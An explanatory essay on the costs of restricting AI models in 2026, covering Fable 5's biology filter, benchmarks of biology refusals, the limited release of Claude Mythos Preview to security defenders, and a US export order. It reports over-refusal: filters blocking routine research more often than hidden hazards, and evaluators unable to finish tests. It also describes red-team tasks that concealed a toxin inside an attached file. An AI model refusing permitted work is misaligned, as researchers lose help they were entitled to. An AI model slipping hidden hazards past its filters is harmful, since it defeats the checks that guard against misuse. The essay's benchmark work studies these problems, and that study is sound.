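A vaccine researcher responding to a Nigerian government call for work on Lassa fever tried three AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help with choosing viral sequences for a vaccine. The Chinese company DeepSeek's model gave more help, and the researcher used it to design vaccine components. The account doesn't include the model versions, so the Claude model may not have been Fable 5.

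These accounts are unverified and come from people who had a reason to complain, and they can't show how common the problem is. They are better evidence of where blocked users go. A diabetes researcher was planning to leave OpenAI for Claude, the Taiwanese virologist felt forced to use other services, and the Lassa researcher had already found a substitute. Much of the revenue a developer loses by blocking users goes to a rival, so the social cost is mainly the lost time and whatever the substitute does worse. That cost may have been small for the Lassa researcher, but anyone with bad intentions could have asked DeepSeek's model the same questions.

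The complaints about verification suggest a more lasting loss for scientists who pay for their own accounts. They are likely to wait longest for access, because a company can vet a large institution more cheaply than it can vet thousands of individuals, and an institution is easier to hold responsible. Some of these scientists work where specialist software and equipment are also scarce, so the model could be worth more to them than to a colleague in a well-funded laboratory.

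### How often models refuse biology

Three groups published tests of biology refusals in 2026. Their results look contradictory until one compares what each group asked.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks, 61 of which are routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. The other 46 conceal a hazard. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is toxic.

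Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than it refused the hazards. The two rates were strongly correlated across combinations (0.91), which the researchers take as a sign that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model could reason. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks and the model declined another 4 per cent.

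Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both sets. If one combination had both highest rates, it would have blocked 62 per cent of the hazards and 74 per cent of the routine work. Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio, the share of misuse blocked divided by the share of legitimate use blocked, would then be about 0.84, assuming each block had the same effect. Such a filter is worthwhile only if the total harm from misuse would be at least 1.2 times the total benefit of legitimate use. That is possible in biology, where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic.

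The ratio probably makes the filters look worse than they are, because Wintermute and colleagues hid the hazards on purpose and a careless misuser would be easier to catch. They also say the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. But that is little comfort to a user who wants help with ordinary research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of the paper's authors, Patrick Boyle, describing his daily experience with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

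In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) set out to show that ranking models by their overall refusal rates can put them in the wrong order. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share the same task but have different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. They put all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. Overall refusal rates ranged from below 1 per cent to about 95 per cent.

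They then calculated Youden's J for each model:

J = refusal rate on dual-use requests − refusal rate on benign requests

Suppose one model refuses 60 per cent of requests at every level of risk, while another refuses none of the benign requests, 30 per cent of the borderline ones and 80 per cent of the dual-use ones. The first has an overall refusal rate of 60 per cent but a J of 0, because its refusals are unrelated to risk. The second refuses about 37 per cent overall and has a J of 0.8. In the actual results, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 per cent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dual-use requests.

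A model with a high J can still have a high social cost, because the dual-use requests have a legitimate research setting. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, which could be a first step toward an antidote. Refusing it counts as a success in J. Weidener and colleagues also tested the models on 15 requests that explicitly aimed at harm. All four Claude models refused every time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused only 1 in 75 attempts.

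*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives a more favourable picture of how well models treat ordinary biology. It put 542 questions, written by 15 experts, to 52 models ten times each. A model should refuse to answer 398 of the questions for the general public and should answer the other 144. Refusals on the first set ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the second set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst, answering 76.3 per cent, and most of the harmless questions it refused were close to dangerous topics.

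The answer set consists mainly of harmless biology and general questions about risky subjects, so it tests a model's usefulness to students learning about viruses more than to working virologists. The refuse set contains much of the professional research that a filter can interrupt, including 149 questions on dual-use biomedical research. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these to the public but answer them for verified researchers. A model that refuses all 149 to everyone gets full marks for them, even though legitimate users who are unverified go without answers.

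Developers have begun to publish BioTIER scores. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 64.6 per cent of the refuse set and ranked second of 13 models. A ranking that leaves out scores on harmless questions has the weakness Weidener and colleagues identified, because a model that refused everything would come first.

Scores also change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusal rate on the refuse set had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent within weeks, while its score on harmless questions had hardly changed. At least on questions like these, a developer can therefore block more of the dangerous material without blocking many more students.

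These studies did not measure Fable 5's own refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues ran their tests in May, before its launch, and Wintermute and colleagues did not include it. But Opus 4.8, Fable 5's first fallback, refused about 95 per cent of the BioTIER refuse set, so it may also have refused many of the riskier requests that Fable 5 passed to it in June. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside evaluators could not complete their tests of Fable 5 because the system refused some questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. This is an example of the lost outside scrutiny that Anderljung and Hazell describe.

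### From a refusal rate to a social cost

A refusal rate becomes a cost only when one knows how many requests people make and what a blocked answer would have been worth. For a given month,

social cost = R × b × ℓ × v

where R is the number of biology requests, b is the share that the filter blocks, ℓ is the share of blocked requests that are legitimate, and v is the average value lost on each of those after fallback or switching. To agree with the earlier definition of social cost, v must include the developer's lost profit and any loss to third parties, and subtract the extra profit of rivals.

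The following figures are invented. Suppose the launch filter blocked a million requests a month, and 85 per cent of them were elementary.

| | Blocked requests | Share legitimate | Value lost per request | Monthly social cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elementary and medical | 850,000 | 100% | $0.05 | $42,500 |
| Professional research | 150,000 | 99% | $4.00 | $594,000 |

If an update unblocked all the elementary questions and none of the professional ones, blocked requests would fall by 85 per cent but the social cost would fall by only about 7 per cent. If Opus handled professional questions nearly as well as Fable 5, so that the loss on each was 10 cents, the same update would remove about 74 per cent of the cost. Whether Anthropic's August update solved most of the problem or hardly any of it therefore depends on the value lost when a question falls back to Opus (the last column of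 inputs), which is also the least known quantity.

The benchmarks can be used to estimate only b, and only roughly, because their authors chose the questions. A benchmark with many virology questions will produce a higher refusal rate than real traffic in which most people ask about their health. Nobody has published the number of biology requests to Fable 5, the share of its fallbacks that involved biology, or the share of blocked requests that were legitimate. There are also no figures on how many blocked users switched to another model or stopped asking, or on how much time they lost.

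Anthropic could easily find out some of these. At launch it kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It has since exempted some business customers, but it could still count biology fallbacks in the traffic it keeps and see what those users did next. To estimate v, it could give a sample of blocked research questions to both models and ask biologists how much time or money the better answer would have saved them. The blinded comparison of hypotheses did part of this, but it recorded only which answer the scientists preferred.

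Multiplying by the number of requests can also understate the loss when requests depend on one another. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps to design a protein, and the filter has a 5 per cent chance of blocking each step. If a single refusal ends the job and the blocks are independent, about 40 per cent of jobs fail (1 minus 0.95 to the tenth power). A fallback does less damage than a refusal because the weaker model may be able to carry on.

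The share of legitimate requests, ℓ, affects the social cost much less than it affects the harm averted. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent in the example would increase the cost of blocking professional research by less than 1 per cent, but would reduce malicious requests from 1,500 to 150 a month.

### The harm averted

Blocking elementary questions prevented little harm directly, because the answers are in textbooks. Blocking them was useful because it made the filter harder to trick while Anthropic improved it. For professional research, the case for the filter depends on whether Fable 5 would give a dangerous group significant help that the group could not get elsewhere.

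In August, Anthropic reported that in its own tests Fable 5 could give such an actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not find anywhere else. It was somewhat more guarded in the system card, the document of test results that accompanied the launch. There it judged that the underlying model could help with known chemical or biological weapons but did not cross its threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

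These are the developer's own assessments, and outsiders can't check them fully because publishing the details could be dangerous. The developer has a reason to exaggerate the danger, since that would justify its restrictions and advertise the power of its model, but also a reason to understate it, since that would let the company sell more.

There is some evidence of suspicious use. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites the New York Times, Anthropic closed several accounts in 2026. One user had reached Claude from an unsupported region through American servers. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads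 and evades immunity.

Anthropic could not tell whether these researchers meant harm. Closing their accounts may have prevented some harm if they did, but it added to the social cost if they didn't. Still, hiding one's location and purpose is a fair reason for suspicion. The Korea Times reports some scepticism about Anthropic's claims of possible weapons-related use. Anthropic acted on how these people behaved across their accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time could easily miss.

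*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, is the best experimental evidence on what AI adds in a laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus, with or without help from AI models. Marshall and colleagues summarise the trial as finding no statistically significant improvement overall, but signs of progress on some individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

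The trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. It provides little evidence about Fable 5, which came out about a year later and is much more capable. Anthropic is also worried about well-resourced groups, whose members may already have laboratory skills, but the published wet-lab trials seem to have tested only novices.

When other models will answer a question, refusing it on Claude prevents less harm and has a lower social cost. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions in the BioTIER refuse set at least some of the time, and adding five other permissive models raised the total only to 388. Refusing such a question on Claude does little to keep the information from someone who is willing to try another model. But Marshall and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy. An older model may give a confidently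 worded protocol that fails, and someone without training would find that hard to notice.

The case for the filter is strongest for abilities that permissive models don't yet have, such as predicting how a change to a virus will affect its behavior. The protection may be short-lived even then, because SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at around four months. A four-month delay can still be worthwhile, especially if vaccine makers and public health agencies get the ability in the meantime.

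In the invented example, blocking professional research costs $594,000 a month, or about $7 million a year. If an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, the filter would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by 7 in a million to break even. Even a fairly small chance that Anthropic is right about uplift would be enough to justify the filter at that cost. But if the filter delays new drugs and vaccines, and the loss is closer to $7 billion a year, it would have to reduce the yearly chance by 7 in a thousand, and few people would be confident that blocking a single company's model could do that.

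Verification lets legitimate research go ahead while the filter still applies to everyone else. It works only if the vetting keeps out the people who worry Anthropic, and some of them may have good credentials. The platform behind some of the suspicious requests served working life scientists, many of whom might have passed a check of degrees and publications.

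## Claude Mythos Preview and the security researchers left out

In April 2026, two months before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to organisations it had selected. Fable 5's biology filter blocked one subject in a model that anyone could buy, whereas this restriction kept nearly everyone from using the model at all. Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws in software, but many people who find and repair such flaws for a living had no access. Part of their loss fell on the public, because a repaired program is safer for everyone who runs it. Anthropic may have lost little, or even gained.

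### Nine weeks of restricted access

In its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other developers to build models this capable before long, and wanted defenders to start on repairs first. (The economist Joshua Gans has modelled this kind of defensive head start.)

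Defenders got access through Project Glasswing. It included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The article *Release tension* notes that this was five times the price of Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most powerful public model.

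On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

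A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Its filter sent any request it classed as cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, and in Anthropic's tests the filter stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model without that filter. Programmers therefore gained most of the new model's abilities, but on the blocked tasks, security researchers outside the programme gained little beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered. Later in June, a US government order temporarily shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

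On 6 October, Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. A professional who qualified for it but did not work for a Glasswing partner may have waited six months for a model of this class with fewer blocks.

### Why one person's repair protects other people

Unlike a writing tool, which mostly benefits the person who uses it, a tool that finds software flaws mostly benefits other people, because the person who repairs a program usually owns very few of the machines that run it.

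Suppose a volunteer maintains a free program that runs on 10 million machines, and fixing one flaw saves each machine's owner an expected 5 cents. The fix is worth $500,000, but the volunteer earns nothing from it and might pay $20 for a tool that finds the flaw. If a developer refuses to sell the volunteer that tool, the developer loses at most $20, while the machines' owners lose $500,000. These figures are invented, but the proportions may be plausible. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library that billions of devices use.

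Attackers also need only one unrepaired flaw, which makes repairs by different people depend on each other. Imagine a hospital network that relies on ten programs from ten makers, where a break-in through any one of them is enough. Say that a given attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding a way through a program whose maker lacks the tool, and a 5 per cent chance if the maker has it. If the chances are independent, the attacker's overall chance of getting in is:

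| Makers with the tool | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 89% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% |

Giving the tool to the first of the ten makers lowers the hospital's risk by about 2 percentage points, and giving it to the last lowers it by almost 10. Excluding only one maker therefore leaves the hospital at substantially higher risk, even though the hospital never asked Anthropic for anything. The effect would be weaker in real networks than in the table, because they have several layers of defence and a single flaw often gets an attacker only part of the way.

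The same spillovers also help people outside the programme. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla fixes flaws with Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the organisations it added in June largely for these wider benefits, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Two hundred well-chosen partners can therefore protect a large fraction of all computer users. The social cost of the exclusions comes from flaws that no partner looks for, often in less widely used software, and from flaws that a partner finds later than an outsider would have.

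### What the partners found and how much they fixed

In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them in those grades, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

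Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. It gave much more detail on a separate project, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). For flaws of high or critical severity, the counts on 22 May were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
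| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic passed on some of the 530 flaws unchecked because maintainers asked for them directly, so not every row is strictly a subset of the one above. But the model was finding flaws much faster than people could deal with them. If the unchecked flaws held up as well as the checked ones did, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove to be high or critical. Maintainers had patched about 2 per cent of that number.

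Each flaw takes a lot of human work. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch, and users have to install it. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor reports that other people had generated with AI. By Anthropic's count, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches, so it will rise as slower patches are finished.

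Anthropic offered two further reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days to act before a flaw becomes public, and many had received their reports only recently. Some also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few patches.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, found it strange in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that so few flaws had patches. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not back with details. Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but it could still have published how many flaws each partner had fixed.

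The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calculated a lower repair rate for flaws of every severity. It found that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported to them, or 6 per cent. It also said that under 1 per cent of all the flaws found had been patched, but that figure divides patches to open-source programs by the 10,000 flaws in partners' software, which Anthropic counts separately.

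Excluding some defenders does less harm because there are too few people to make repairs. On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report. Another researcher searching the same open-source programs would mostly have made that queue longer. A company that repairs its own code doesn't have to join the queue. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for business customers, used the public model Opus 4.7 and helped them patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Companies like these, with staff ready to make repairs, probably lost more from being refused the stronger model than independent researchers did.

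### Who was left out

*Cut Off*, Leicht's essay on access to advanced AI, describes security start-ups in San Francisco, technology contractors on the American east coast and allied governments finding only American organisations on the list of launch partners. They could not turn to OpenAI instead, because it also limited the release of its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-cyber. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme would have reached one in a thousand.

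These groups lost different things. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products. If a start-up without Mythos Preview loses a customer to one of them, the customer still gets protection, so most of the start-up's loss is business stealing. The social cost would be larger if the start-up closed, because customers would have fewer firms to choose from and might pay more.

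An independent researcher who finds a flaw can often claim a reward from the software's maker. If the maker's staff find it first with Mythos Preview, the researcher loses the reward but users still get the fix. Leaving the researcher out hurts users only when the researcher would have looked somewhere nobody else did. Outsiders tend to look in odd places, which is one reason software companies pay them.

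Volunteer maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme for open-source projects, but many received reports of flaws the model had found without being able to use it themselves. By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches as well as to find flaws. Maintainers without access had more flaws to fix and no help from the model with writing patches, the step that was taking the most time. The ability to write good patches may have been the most valuable thing that Anthropic withheld from them.

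No organisations outside the United States were launch partners, although the June expansion helped some of them. A hospital group or water company in a country that still had no partner could benefit from repairs to Windows or Firefox, but it could not use the model to scan software its own staff had written, and nobody else was likely to scan it for them.

Anthropic offered partial substitutes. By May, its Cyber Verification Program had begun letting security professionals use the public models with some safeguards removed. Anthropic also shared, on request, the instructions and software that partners had built around Mythos Preview. The excluded defenders' loss therefore depends on how much worse the public models were than Mythos Preview.

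### Whether public models find the same flaws

Researchers at two security companies tried to answer this by testing weaker models on some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the two teams gave the models different amounts of help.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reports tests by the security company AISLE. He and his colleagues isolated the code containing a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, explained what the code did, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

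A model that finds real flaws is of limited use if it also reports flaws that don't exist. After a reader raised this, Fort's team gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Three models wrongly reported a flaw every time, and only one was right in every run on both the flawed and repaired code. A maintainer short of time would get little from a tool that raises such false alarms unless someone else sorted its reports first.

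The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* and many commentators took Fort's results as evidence against Anthropic's claims. But the models in his tests did not have to search for the right piece of code. Fort himself says the tests cover only what happens after something else has narrowed the search to it. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes the same objection and adds that the small models received hints about what kind of flaw to look for.

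AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, answers part of this objection. It describes a simple program that runs small models over whole codebases without telling them where to look. AISLE says the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed.

Results from another company, Semgrep, point the other way. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five public models the whole file that contained each flaw, then only the relevant function (a short, self-contained piece of the file), and ran each test eight times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, the three leading commercial models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 24 runs. Given only that function, they identified the flaw, at least in broad terms, in all 24. For the OpenBSD flaw, only one of 40 whole-file runs put the right function first, and that run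 used the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-plus.

Most of the difficulty in these tests was therefore knowing where to look. A defender with a good system for narrowing the search could replace a fair part of what Mythos Preview offered, but a small firm that just typed a question into a public model could replace very little of it. AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools, so they benefit if customers believe that the system around the model matters. Neither set of tests included Mythos Preview, so they can't show how far ahead it was.

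Mozilla's results are closer to a direct comparison. According to Anthropic, the 271 flaws Mozilla found with Mythos Preview were more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. The gap may partly reflect more effort the second time, or differences between the two versions. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with Schneier's flat statement that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws. That April, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So Mythos Preview was probably well ahead of most models, though it may not have been alone.

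Open-weight models took longer to catch up. AISI found that the best one it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks. So two months after the Glasswing announcement, a defender who relied on downloadable models was still working at about the level of Opus 4.6, which had found less than a tenth as many flaws for Mozilla as Mythos Preview had.

### The balance between attackers and defenders

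Harm averted and social cost are slightly easier to compare here than in biology, because much of each is damage from attacks. Selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have caused some attacks and prevented others. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at very roughly $500 billion a year, or about $86 billion over the nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. If general release had raised that damage by 3 per cent through new attacks and lowered it by 1 per cent through extra repairs, withholding the model would have saved a net $1.7 billion or so. If the percentages were reversed, withholding it would have cost the same amount.

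In the first few weeks, general release would probably have helped attackers more than defenders. Criminals can use a flaw the day they find it, while defenders have to wait for a patch and then for users to install it. The long queue of unrepaired flaws in May supports this view. Over a longer period the advantage may shift to defenders, because repaired flaws stay repaired. The case for a short restriction is therefore much stronger than for a long one, especially if other developers soon reach the same level. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to do so within 6 to 12 months.

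The estimate also assumes that the restriction worked. By late April, Anthropic was investigating reports that a small group of unauthorised people had used Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*. A leak to a few curious outsiders would barely change the estimate, but if a capable criminal group gained access, the restriction would avert less harm while still excluding honest researchers.

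### How withholding may have paid

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, but critics and some neutral observers have pointed to three ways the company may have gained.

One is reputation. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, described Project Glasswing as both good brand-building and a responsible safety measure. He told Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, that the approach would appeal to heads of security at large companies, who decide a lot of AI spending. The programme was cheap for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $30 billion a year in April. The full $100 million in credits equalled a little over one day's revenue, and providing them cost Anthropic only what it spent running the model. Axios reported that a stock market listing might value the company at nearly $800 billion.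 If the publicity raised that value by even 0.1 per cent, the gain would be nearly eight times the face value of the credits.

There is no good way to measure the real effect on reputation. Anthropic's revenue had jumped 58 per cent in March, before the announcement, so fast growth afterwards would not show that Mythos Preview caused it.

Anthropic may also have gained from withholding the model because computing capacity was scarce. Richard Whaling, of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but thought the company probably didn't have enough chips to serve the model widely. Axios reported that customers faced tighter usage limits and occasional outages that spring.

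If all of a developer's chips are in use, it can sell more of one model only by selling less of another. Suppose an hour on a group of chips earns $100 in profit when it runs Opus. If Mythos Preview sells for five times as much per token but also takes five times as much computing per token, the same hour earns $100 from Mythos Preview, so withholding it costs the developer nothing. The ratio of computing costs is not public, but a price five times higher is consistent with a ratio of five.

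A shortage of chips also lowers the social cost of withholding Mythos Preview, because widening access would have taken capacity away from people using Opus. The reduction is smaller when the excluded users would have created large spillovers. If an hour of chip time is worth $150 to society when used for Opus and $1,000 when used to repair widely used software with Mythos Preview, society loses $850 and the developer loses nothing. When capacity is short, giving priority to organisations whose software protects the most people is probably better than selling to the highest bidder, who would ignore those spillovers.

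The remaining gain from withholding a model is protection from copying. Leicht argues that developers six to nine months behind the leaders keep up partly through distillation, which requires broad access to the leading models. If a rival can copy a model within half a year, its developer has little time to earn back the cost of training. Some of the developer's gain from preventing this comes at the expense of users, who would have benefited from cheap copies. But copies without safeguards would also have helped attackers, so Anthropic's commercial interest partly coincides with the public's.

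Putting these together gives

private cost = profit forgone on the withheld model − profit from using the same chips for other models − gain in reputation − profit protected from copying

The private cost could be positive or negative. With invented figures of $200 million, $170 million, $25 million and $20 million, in that order, it would be minus $15 million.

### Altman's charge and Anthropic's answer

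Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in a podcast that April. According to ShopiFreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared this to a company telling people it has built a bomb to drop on them and then offering them a bomb shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and had his own reasons to say this. His comparison is also partly unfair, because the $100 million in Project Glasswing was credit that Anthropic gave its partners. OpenAI went on to restrict GPT-5.5-cyber and, months later, its Astra models.

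Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought the June launch revealed Anthropic's real motives. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complains that the company had added some guardrails to a supposedly dangerous model and sold it to anyone who could pay. The timing did look convenient, since Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

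Anthropic says it based its decision on safeguards. In May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially, which would make the private cost positive.

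The dates fit Anthropic's account and its critics' equally well, because the safeguards were not the only thing that changed between April and June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which may mean that they were cheaper to run. Anthropic was still short of capacity, so it planned to remove Fable 5 from subscription plans after two weeks unless it could find enough. But Marcus overlooks what Anthropic still withheld. Its April warning was mainly about hacking, and it blocked hacking in the public model even though this annoyed paying customers. If Anthropic had invented the danger to get attention, it would have had less reason to keep those restrictions once it had the attention.

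### If withholding costs the developer nothing

If withholding Mythos Preview had zero or negative private cost for Anthropic, the company had a reason to withhold it even if the danger was tiny or imaginary. Outsiders would then learn almost nothing about the danger from the decision and would have to judge the danger from direct evidence, such as AISI's tests. If Amodei is right that the company gave up significant profit, the decision is some evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, though it could still have been mistaken.

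A negative private cost also removes the usual pressure to widen access. A developer that loses money each week it restricts access has a reason to improve its filters, vet applicants quickly and let in as many honest customers as it safely can. A developer that gains from scarcity has much less reason to hurry, and the people harmed by the delay, such as a volunteer maintainer or the owners of 10 million machines, cannot make the developer compensate them. Anthropic did widen access, from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, so any gain from scarcity did not stop it from letting more defenders in.

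The private cost also changes over time. It rises when a developer buys more chips, because releasing the withheld model would no longer take chips from other products. It may also rise when a rival starts selling something similar and customers begin to leave. A developer that follows its private cost would therefore tend to withhold a model while computing capacity is short and release it when capacity is plentiful or a competitor appears, and neither condition depends much on how many flaws maintainers have repaired. To tell whether this happened with Mythos Preview, an outsider would need Anthropic's records of how much spare computing capacity it had in April, how many organisations asked for access and were refused, and what they had offered to pay.

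## The June 2026 order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic itself decided who got access to Mythos Preview and when. In June 2026, however, a US government order abruptly shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers had already begun to use. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. The private cost is easier to bound than in most cases because Anthropic disclosed its revenue for that quarter when it filed to sell shares in October.

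### From the order to the return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night and left Opus 4.8 and its other models on sale.

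An order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone partly because US export law can apply to foreigners inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, since the order also covered people such as a Canadian on a temporary visa in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic risked a penalty for every foreign user it missed, but the order set none for shutting out Americans, so it was safer to shut out everyone.

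Lawyers questioned whether the order was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The law firm also found no precedent for applying the rules behind the order, which concern foreign military intelligence, to every foreign person in the world.

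Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July, after the government lifted the controls on 30 June. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners.

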